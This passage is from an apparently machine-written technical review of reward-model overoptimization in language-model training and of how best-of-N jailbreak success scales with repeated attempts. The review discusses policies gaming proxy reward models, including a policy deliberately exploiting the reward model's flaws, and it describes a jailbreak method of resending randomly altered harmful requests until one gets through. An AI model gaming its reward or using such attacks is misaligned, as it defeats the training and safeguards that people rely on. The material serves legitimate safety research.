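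The researchers took 1,000 user prompts from LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each prompt, which they grouped into 300 pairs. The gold model labelled the pairs, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on different amounts of this data, from 600 comparisons to the full set. They tested the proxies on 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each, using best-of-n selection with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any n.

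With M as the number of comparisons, their law is

gain ∝ √(the smaller of ln M and KL)

When data are plentiful, KL is the smaller quantity and the gain grows as √KL, which Gao and colleagues call d, so this part of the law agrees with the initial rise in their formulas. Once KL passes the limit set by the data, further optimization adds nothing. The law levels off instead of turning down because it describes the best gain available within a KL limit, and a good optimizer can use less KL than the limit allows. A developer who keeps optimizing against the proxy can still lose quality.

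The experiment mainly tested the effect of more preference data. The researchers fitted four formulas, each with two free constants, to the peak gain at ten values of M. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, in four of their ten settings.

| Setting | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B proxy, clean labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
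| 0.6B proxy, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B proxy, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B proxy, clean labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all settings with clean labels, the square-root law had an R² of 0.970 to 0.992. In the noisy settings, the researchers drew each label at random according to the Bradley–Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of the labels and lowered R² to between 0.947 and 0.963. Replacing best-of-n selection with "tilting" made almost no difference to the fits. Tilting is a gentler rule that weights every answer by e raised to a multiple of its proxy score, which approximates the result of ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

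The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they do much less to separate √(ln M) from ln M. For the smallest proxy the two were statistically indistinguishable, and with noisy labels ln M fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better. The two curves are nearly the same over this range. If they agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most 4% of the total rise. Even for the rise from 600 to 3 billion comparisons, the square-root law predicts 2.1 times the rise measured up to 300,000, and the logarithm predicts 2.5 times. Under both laws, a developer needs many times more data for each further improvement.

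Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so the gain could come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might see a different curve.

### How far to optimize on a given dataset

Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL limit grow with ln M, because slower growth leaves some of the data's value unused and faster growth risks overoptimization. Their theory gives a range for the rate. The largest KL that any method could use grows as ln M, while the gain they could guarantee stops increasing at a KL that grows half as fast. Ten times as much data therefore supports between 1.2 and 2.3 extra nats. Since the KL of best-of-n selection is about ln n − 1, a developer who found n = 100 best with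 10,000 comparisons could raise n to between 316 and 1,000 with 100,000.

The exact theorem contains ln(pM) rather than ln M, where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Best-of-n selection in this experiment stopped at 8 nats, which equals ln M at about 3,000 comparisons. If the best KL were exactly ln M, larger datasets would have brought no further gain, but the peak kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. Nobody knows p for a real system, so a developer still has to measure the best KL once before using the law to adjust it.

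### Retraining the proxy

Developers can also collect comparisons on the optimized model's answers and train a new proxy, repeating this several times. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. They supposed that reinforcement learning covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh proxy for each. One round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(alpha − beta·ln(d/k)). Adding up k such rounds gives

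R = d(alpha − beta·ln d + beta·ln k)

so retraining adds beta·d·ln k to the gold reward of a single long run. It reduces the loss that beta describes and leaves the alpha term alone.

The estimate assumes that alpha and beta stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, so that k rounds of d/k take the model as far as one run of d. The second assumption comes from the observation that d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

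In the earlier example with alpha = 1 and beta = 0.5, gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. Splitting that distance into two rounds would raise the reward by 0.94 to 2.30. With three rounds, each would cover less than 1 nat, where the formula is unreliable, so Gao and colleagues say the result can hold only up to some maximum k. The coefficients are also unlikely to stay constant over many rounds, because every new round, run to its own peak, would then bring the same gain as the first.

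Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with open models. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. In each round, they collected labels on answers to 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

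Retraining the proxy considerably reduced overoptimization. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats of KL and fell below its starting level. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL if each round began from the initial policy. Training each new proxy on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best. But the improvement flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

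Starting each round from the previous round's model, as Gao and colleagues' estimate assumes, worked worst. The model overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Long optimization had made its answers less varied, so later rounds had less variety to learn from. Starting from a blend of old and new models worked better and improved steadily, but it never matched a full restart, and the worst runs still did not recover.

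This evidence about the formula is indirect, because Wolf and colleagues did not fit alpha or beta and ran a full-length optimization in every round, whereas the estimate divides one run into shorter pieces that may each stop before the decline. Their results still cast doubt on both assumptions, since the proxies improved from round to round and a damaged policy could not simply continue from where it was. The shrinking gains look a little like ln k, but the pooled data also grew fourfold, which could explain the improvement without the formula.

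### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

Another way to limit overoptimization is to train several proxies and distrust answers that they score differently. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If four proxies give an answer a score of 2 and the fifth gives it 7, the mean is 3 and the lowest score is 2. The variance is 4, so with a multiple of 0.5 the penalized score is 1.

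Under best-of-n selection, the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules prevented any decline in gold reward up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Averaging the proxies' scores still led to a decline when a quarter of the labels were wrong, because one proxy that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average. Final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Four or five proxies were enough to get most of the benefit.

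Under PPO, the two cautious rules only reduced the decline. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of the weight needed with a single proxy, eliminated the rest without noticeably reducing performance. The result held when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

These experiments do not show how ensembles affect alpha and beta, since nobody fitted the formulas to the results. A lower beta would move the peak to higher KL, and if the peak moved past 8.4 nats, the best-of-n curve would appear to have no peak.

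Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and also varied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

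All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries, the smallest ones averaged 65.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's choices, even at larger sizes.

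Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues. Both kinds beat a single reward model, but neither eliminated overoptimization, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake and optimization exploited it. For example, models tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and summarizers became too wordy when tuned for quality and too brief when tuned for factual accuracy. An ensemble can detect a mistake only if its members disagree about it, so it offers little protection against a bias that every member learns from the same human labels.

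The lowest-score rule worked well for Coste and colleagues, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. Wolf and colleagues instead combined proxies from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores was no better than using the latest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, both the average and the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling all the data.

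Running five reward models takes a lot of compute, and later researchers have looked for versions that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including one shared model with many small output layers and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several others.

Pessimism means lowering an answer's score where the data provide little information about it. Any method of estimating that uncertainty will do, not only an ensemble. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on an ordinary estimate of the reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the right answers. They also list *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), among the works showing that such corrections reduce overoptimization.

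### Human judges and other kinds of reward

In all of these experiments, the curves are based on scores from models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human choices but evaluated the results with a larger reward model and Google's PaLM 2. None of the studies fitted either formula to people's ratings of optimized answers. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and policies that change through training as subjects for future work.

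An older experiment came closer to testing this with real human data. Eisenstein and colleagues recount that in 2022 Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in two, trained a reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one model and used the other to measure the result. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Both reward models had the same pretraining, so the gap probably underestimates the overoptimization.

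Newer training often uses rubrics, lists of criteria that a model checks one by one, or automatic checks, such as running tests on a program. None of these studies fitted the formulas to rewards of that kind either. The story-writing experiment with Qwen3 models found that quality rose and then fell under model judges, but it plotted quality against training steps instead of KL. Automatic checks may give a different curve, which probably depends on the check. Comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known solution leaves little room for error, while a program can pass a weak set of tests without working.

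## Why is the reward curve smooth, and what makes it turn down?

Gold reward rises at first because even a mediocre proxy tends to score better answers higher, and the rise slows because each further gain requires more KL divergence than the last. The curve turns down when the answers with the highest proxy scores are worse than those ranked slightly lower. It looks smooth largely because it averages over many prompts.

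### The limit on the rise

The square root in the best-of-n formula reflects a general limit. Aouad and colleagues prove that if the initial policy's rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy at a given KL from the initial one can raise average reward by at most σ√(2·KL).

The first step is an inequality that holds for any number f that depends on the answer:

average of f under the new policy ≤ KL + ln(average of e^f under the initial policy)

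The proof uses a third policy, which multiplies the initial probability of each answer by e^f and rescales the results to add up to one. The KL divergence of the new policy from this third policy equals the right side of the inequality minus the left. KL divergence is never negative, so the right side is at least as large as the left.

The second step sets f to t times the difference between an answer's reward and the initial average, where t is any positive number. The left side is then t times the gain in average reward. For Gaussian rewards, the logarithm on the right equals t²σ²/2. Dividing both sides by t gives

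gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, so setting t = √(2·KL)/σ, which minimizes the right side, gives the tightest limit. Both terms then equal σ√(KL/2), and their sum is σ√(2·KL).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, shows that the same limit holds for any rewards with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The limit depends only on how rewards are distributed under the initial policy, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it. Real gold scores are only roughly Gaussian. Aouad and colleagues examined 8,192 answers to each of four prompts, and all four sets of scores had a longer tail on the low side.

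Best-of-n selection comes close to the limit on reward gain at a given KL. At n = 100, KL is 3.62 nats, which limits the gain to 2.69σ, and the highest of 100 Gaussian draws is on average 2.51σ above the mean. Doubling that gain would take more than 2 million draws.

### Noise lowers the curve but does not bend it down

These figures assume that the developer selects by gold reward. Suppose the developer instead selects by a proxy score, which is the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise with the same variance. Proxy scores then have a standard deviation of √2·σ, so the best of 100 answers scores about 3.55σ above average on the proxy. On average, half of that lead comes from noise, so the gold gain is 1.77σ.

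| n | Limit at this KL | Selecting by gold reward | Selecting by the noisy proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.67σ | 1.54σ | 1.09σ |
| 100 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ | 1.77σ |
| 1,000 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ | 2.29σ |

Gao and colleagues prove in general that, with Gaussian noise, the real share of the lead is the variance of the gold reward divided by the combined variance of gold reward and noise. If the noise had nine times the variance of the gold reward, only a tenth of the lead would be real and the gain at n = 100 would be 0.79σ, though it would still grow with every further draw.

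David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who classified the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into four kinds in 2018, call this one regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players, but a taller team is still better on average than a random one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The comparison explains why the proxy overestimates the quality of the selected response. It does not by itself explain a decline, because in the noisy example every winner is overrated and gold reward still rises.

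*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that errors do not harm best-of-n selection if they leave the proxy's ranking of answers unchanged.

### What a decline requires

For best-of-n selection, there is an exact condition for a decline. It concerns the calibration curve C(q), the average gold reward of the answers at rank q, where q is again an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 to 1. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from the known result that

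expected gold reward = average of C(q), with weight n·q^(n−1)

As n grows, the weight shifts towards the top ranks. At n = 64, nearly half of it lies in the top 1%. If C rises up to q = 1, gold reward never falls as n grows, whatever else is wrong with the proxy. Gui and colleagues also prove that the gold-reward curve has no more turning points than C. Averaging can remove turning points but not add them, which is one reason the curve is smooth.

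Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that gold reward under best-of-n selection changes direction at most once. This is true if C also changes direction at most once, but not in general. Suppose gold reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Average gold reward under best-of-n selection then rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45 and rises again to 0.63 by n = 1,000.

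In this example, a developer who stopped at n = 45 would see no sign of the good answers in the top 0.1%, and bad answers there would be just as hard to notice. Answers above a given rank have little effect until n is large enough to reach them, so a curve that is still rising at n = 100 is weak evidence about n = 10,000.

Gui and colleagues found few declines in real data. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt and correctness as the gold reward. In six of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by proxy score was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. Only one combination met their test for a rise followed by a fall, peaking at n = 2 and losing 6 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three others got worse from the first extra draw, losing between 8 and 17 points. But n = 32 is only 2.5 nats, so the study could not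 have detected the later declines that Gao and colleagues found.

### Leaving the training data

The usual explanation of a decline is that optimization leads to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. The earlier example of answer length shows how this could produce a curve of the right shape.

Let x be an answer's length, measured in standard deviations above the initial policy's average, and let the proxy's score equal x. True quality is x − 0.2(x² − 1), which rises with length up to x = 2.5 and falls beyond it. Only 0.6% of the initial policy's answers are longer than that, so training data drawn from that policy would contain almost no cases where the longer answer was worse.

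If lengths are Gaussian, tilting the policy towards high proxy scores moves the average length from 0 to some value s and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL is s²/2 and average quality is s − 0.2s². Since s equals √2·d, this becomes

gold reward = 1.41d − 0.4d²

This is the best-of-n formula with alpha = 1.41 and beta = 0.4. Quality peaks at 1.25 when KL is 3.1 nats and returns to its starting value at 12.5 nats. One missing feature is therefore enough to produce a parabola, but the example does not explain the logarithmic formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning.

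*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) turns the same idea into a general model. It assumes that true quality depends on certain features of an answer and that the proxy's errors come only from other features, which lie outside its training data. Such a proxy could look perfect on answers similar to those it was trained on.

Gui and colleagues had a reward model called Tulu score the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems in several input formats. When Tulu received both question and answer, the correctness of the selected answers did not decline significantly. When it received only the answer, correctness peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at n = 256. The missing question alone does not explain the drop, because hiding the question while keeping the usual conversation format produced no significant decline. The unfamiliar format may have been responsible.

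### The other two kinds of Goodhart

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes causal Goodhart as the case where proxy and goal are correlated but changing one may not change the other. For example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer does not improve it. Gao and colleagues expect this to resemble regressional Goodhart in their experiments, since some of the optimization goes into a feature that does not improve the answer. If padding also made answers worse, it would contribute to a decline in the reward curve.

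In adversarial Goodhart, an agent games the proxy on purpose. When the proxy is a reward model, that agent could be the policy itself, and Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might fail in this case. A policy that recognized the reward model's flaws could exploit them immediately instead of finding them gradually.

### What alpha and beta might measure

Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and alpha as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute beta mostly to extremal Goodhart. On this reading, a larger proxy has a lower beta because it scores unfamiliar answers more accurately.

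The interpretation is plausible but has hardly any direct support. Gao and colleagues inferred it from the shape of the curves and did not vary the two kinds of error separately. To test it, one could add random noise to a proxy's scores and check whether alpha falls while beta stays the same. Their reinforcement-learning results also fit the interpretation poorly. A single alpha worked for every size of proxy, although larger proxies predicted the gold model's preferences better and so should have been less noisy.

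The categories are also less distinct than the two coefficients make them appear. Noise alone can cause a decline if it is heavy-tailed or if its size depends on the quality of the answer. Part of beta could therefore come from noise on ordinary answers.

### A geometric explanation

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the decline without assuming noise. It studies an agent that moves between a finite number of states, such as squares on a grid, and describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and any reward corresponds to a direction through it. Optimization moves the policy as far as possible in the proxy's direction.

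A two-dimensional example shows the effect. A walker wants to get as far north as possible but has a faulty compass that points 60° too far east. Over open ground, following the compass still takes the walker north, but only half as fast as walking due north. Then the walker reaches a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. The only way to get farther in the compass's direction is to move south-east along the wall, and each step that way takes the walker farther south.

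The wall stands for the limits on a policy, since an action's probability can't be below zero or above one. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, moving from the interior to the first wall always increases the true reward. Each wall the policy reaches changes its direction, and the true reward may then start to fall. A smaller angle makes a fall less likely.

Karwowski and colleagues ran small simulated tasks with randomly chosen rewards, and true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, they could calculate when to stop training to prevent any decline, and this worked in every case. But stopping there lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule has to prevent a decline for every true reward within that angle.

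In this account, the path is made of straight segments with sudden corners. The account can explain why true reward turns down, but explaining a smooth curve requires something more, such as gradual optimization or averaging over many cases.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy near answers that the proxy scores reliably. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that whether this works depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the initial policy, but their true quality is no higher.

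For example, suppose the chance that the proxy overrates an answer by more than x points is 1/x³. One answer in a billion is then overrated by more than 1,000 points. A policy that gives such answers 1% of its probability, and otherwise behaves as before, raises average proxy reward by about 10 points or more with a KL of only 0.15 nats.

The policy can get the same 10-point gain with even fewer nats by favoring answers with rarer, larger errors. One answer in 10^18 is overrated by more than a million points, and raising the total probability of these answers to one in 100,000 produces the gain with only 0.0003 nats. The overrated answers are of ordinary quality, so true quality does not improve. If the scores were Gaussian with a σ of 1 point, the square-root limit would require at least 50 nats for a 10-point gain.

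The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL are more likely to grow together. They also note that this failure can't occur if the proxy's scores are bounded or light-tailed. Capping the score can be harmful, though. A trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Kwa and colleagues checked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 answers from Meta's chatbot Llama 2. Pythia's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama 2 answers looked roughly Gaussian, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

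Random samples rarely include the most extreme cases, so they also searched for text that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best result scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's answers, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.4 nats. This is some evidence against catastrophic failure in these two models, which date from 2023 or earlier, though a better search might have found more extreme cases.

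Score distributions are an indirect measure because they mix error with real differences in quality. The spread of the highest scores did worse than guessing when Gui and colleagues used it to predict which combinations of task and reward model would benefit from a limit on n. Checking whether the top-ranked answers were correct worked very well, as did using the proxy's ordinary ranking accuracy.

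### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues' results imply that Gao and colleagues should not have seen a decline if reward models have light tails and their errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were not independent. The features that earn undeserved proxy reward may themselves make an answer worse.

Errors can also depend on quality without favoring bad answers on average. In another of their examples, true quality is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for answers more than 1 point from the average, and has Gaussian errors with mean 0 and variance 4 for the middling answers in between. Average quality then falls from 0.89 among answers with a proxy score of 1.5 to 0.29 among those with a score of 4. Hardly any answers have a true quality near 4, so nearly all those that score 4 are middling answers with large positive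 errors.

Kwa and colleagues give the eventual limit in this example as 0, the initial average. The limit is 1, because the best of the middling answers need slightly less luck than the others to reach extreme scores. The decline at intermediate scores still occurs.

Gui and colleagues worked out what happens under best-of-n selection when gold reward has a fixed minimum and maximum.

| Error in the proxy's score | Gold reward as n grows |
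|---|---|
| Gaussian, equally large for all answers | keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace, with tails that shrink exponentially | rises to a plateau below the maximum |
| heavy-tailed, equally large for all answers | returns to the initial average after any gain |
| Gaussian, largest for the worst answers | can end below the initial average |

The first three rows assume that the error is independent of quality. In simulations up to n = 512, gold reward rose and then fell when the errors had the heaviest tails, but it was still rising at n = 512 when the tails were only slightly heavier than Gaussian. In one simulation with uneven Gaussian errors, gold reward declined even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so high accuracy on ordinary comparisons does not rule out overoptimization.

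### Plateau or decline?

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which applies. Aouad and colleagues' law looks like the weak version because its gain levels off, whereas the gain in Gao and colleagues' formulas falls without limit.

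The plateau comes from a second bound, which depends on the amount of data. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers. If a share p of these is relevant to a given prompt, the data contain information about roughly 2pM candidates, and the best estimate for every other answer is the average. The best possible choice therefore gains no more than the highest of about 2pM Gaussian draws, which the proof bounds by σ√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)). With p at 10%, the limit is 3.90σ for 10,000 comparisons and 4.94σ for a million, however large the policy's KL divergence.

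This is consistent with a decline, because the curve can fall while staying below a flat ceiling. The more fundamental difference is that Aouad and colleagues' proof that the ceiling is nearly reachable uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. An answer the comparisons provide no information about gets the average score, so optimization does not favor it. Expected proxy reward and expected gold reward are then equal for every policy, so one cannot rise while the other falls.

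A trained reward model has no such safeguard. It extends patterns in its data to unfamiliar answers and may score some of them very highly. Whether gold reward levels off or declines therefore depends largely on how the proxy scores such answers. This may be why pessimistic scoring, such as Coste and colleagues' lowest-score rule, helps.

Under best-of-n selection, any decline must eventually flatten, because gold reward approaches the average quality of the answers the proxy ranks highest. Nobody knows where that level lies for Gao and colleagues' proxies. Their longest experiment reached 10 nats, and reaching 20 would take about 1.3 billion answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning can go much further. In Wolf and colleagues' first round of training, it pushed gold reward below its starting level, so that decline is clearly the strong version.

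### Smooth averages, jagged questions

The curves are averages, and results for a single question can look very different. Gao and colleagues give the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | a pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
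| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The selection rule guarantees that the proxy score never falls. The gold score rises, drops sharply and rises again. The gold model also gives a higher score to the pothole than to the sponge, the riddle's usual answer, so even the score used as the truth is unreliable on a single question.

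Averaging over many possible sets of n draws turns each question's jumps into gradual changes. Averaging over questions then smooths the result further by combining curves that turn at different points.

The second kind can even make sudden failures look like a steady decline. Suppose there are three prompts for which a good answer is worth 1 and a flawed one 0, and a proxy that always prefers the flawed one. The initial policy gives a flawed answer to the first prompt one time in 10, to the second one time in 1,000, and to the third one time in 100,000. For each prompt, the selected answer is worth 1 until a flawed answer appears among the n draws, and then it is worth 0.

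The average gold reward is 0.97 at n = 1, then 0.78, 0.63, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.12 as n increases tenfold each time. Each tenfold increase lowers the average by 0.15 to 0.19, so the average falls almost linearly with ln n. KL also grows roughly as ln n, which makes the drop in reward nearly proportional to KL, like the term beta·KL in the best-of-n formula. A developer who chose n from such an average would set it too high for some prompts and too low for others.

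## How does jailbreak success grow with repeated attempts, and where does the power law come from?

Jailbreak success rises quickly over the first attempts and then more slowly, roughly as a power law in the number of attempts. As with the reward curves, much of this shape comes from averaging. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially on a single request, and the power law appears only in the average over many requests because some are far harder than others. Newer measurements suggest that the power law may be only an approximation.

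### The 2024 experiment

Hughes and colleagues found the pattern in December 2024. Their attack sends a harmful request repeatedly, with new random changes to its surface form each time, until a judge model flags an answer as harmful. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing models, and allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request in text, or 7,200 with images or speech. The models they attacked are now several generations old.

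| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | b, 100 to 1,000 | b, 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% | 0.26 | 0.24 |

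The last two columns give the exponent b in −ln(ASR@N) = a·N^(−b) implied by each tenfold increase in N. The two exponents would be equal in a perfect power law, and they differ by at most 0.02 for four of the six models. They differ most for Claude 3 Opus. Hughes and colleagues attribute its levelling-off to their manual review, which rejected some flagged answers after the run on that request had stopped.

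Success in this experiment was mostly luck, since a successful text input produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time when it was sent again. The random changes still mattered because they gave the attacker many different chances. With 500 attempts, varied requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the same requests repeated unchanged, depending on the model.

Forecasts from the first 1,000 attempts had an average error of 4.6 points, with 2.5 for speech, 4.4 for text and 6.3 for images. They consistently underestimated success for models that ended with high attack success rates. Hughes and colleagues attribute part of this to how they produced the curves. They reshuffled each run's recorded attempts many times and averaged the results, because repeating the runs would have been costly. This method treated a request with no success in the first 1,000 attempts as impossible,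 although many such requests succeeded later.

They tried giving these requests small success chances instead, spread over one and a half orders of magnitude below the lowest chance observed. The error fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But for image attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the new forecasts were too high by 32 and 26 points. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on assumptions about requests that have not yet succeeded.

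The number of attempts an attacker needs also depends on the exponent b. Hughes and colleagues described b as consistent for many models, but when Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the text data, it ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini reached a 94.9% attack success rate at 10,000 attempts. If Gemini 1.5 Pro kept following the power law with a b of 0.25, an attacker would need about 300 million attempts per request to reach the same rate.

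### A puzzle about single requests

Let p be the chance that one attempt on a given request succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that all N fail is

(1 − p)^N

which falls exponentially. With p = 1%, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

The averages in the table fall far more slowly. GPT-4o still resisted 51% of the requests after 100 attempts. If all 159 requests had the same p, that share would have dropped to 0.1% by 1,000 attempts, but the actual share was 26%.

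Schaeffer and colleagues identified this puzzle and checked the exponential fall on individual tasks, using both the jailbreak data and results from small Pythia models that tried 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times each. The mathematics results follow the same kind of power law on average, with b between 0.19 and 0.37, so the pattern is not specific to safety training.

The jailbreak data are a weaker check than the mathematics data. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request once an attack succeeded, so the estimate of each request's per-attempt success probability p rests on very few successes. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that these attempts were not fully independent, and suspect this is why two ways of estimating the power-law exponent b agreed less well for jailbreaks than for mathematics.

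### How exponentials add up to a power law

The explanation lies in how p varies across requests. Let f(p) be its probability density, and call the average chance that a request survives N attempts the failure rate, which is 1 − ASR@N:

failure rate = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

If the density behaves like c·p^(b−1) near zero, where c and b are positive constants, then the failure rate approaches a power law with exponent b.

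To prove this, choose a small threshold h. Requests with p above h contribute at most (1 − h)^N to the failure rate. This shrinks exponentially, so for large N it is negligible compared with any power of N.

Below h, the quantity (1 − p)^N lies between e^(−Np/(1−h)) and e^(−Np). These bounds become practically the same when h is small, so e^(−Np) can replace it. The remaining integral is

∫ c·p^(b−1)·e^(−Np) dp, for p from 0 to h

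Substituting s = Np takes the factor N^(−b) outside:

c·N^(−b) ∫ s^(b−1)·e^(−s) ds, for s from 0 to Nh

As N grows, the upper limit goes to infinity and the integral approaches a fixed number, Γ(b), where Γ is the gamma function (the extension of the factorial to fractions). The result is

failure rate ≈ c·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

When failures are rare, −ln(ASR@N) nearly equals the failure rate, so the exponent in the density is also the exponent of the jailbreak curve, and the constant a equals c·Γ(b).

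After N attempts, most requests with a per-attempt success probability p well above 1/N have succeeded, and most with p well below 1/N have not. For small x, the share of requests with p below x is proportional to x^b. Making ten times as many attempts lowers the 1/N threshold tenfold, which multiplies the share of requests that have not yet succeeded by 10^(−b).

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. If the failure rate approaches A·N^(−b) for some constant A, then, under mild conditions on its smoothness, the density near zero must behave like

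(A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1)

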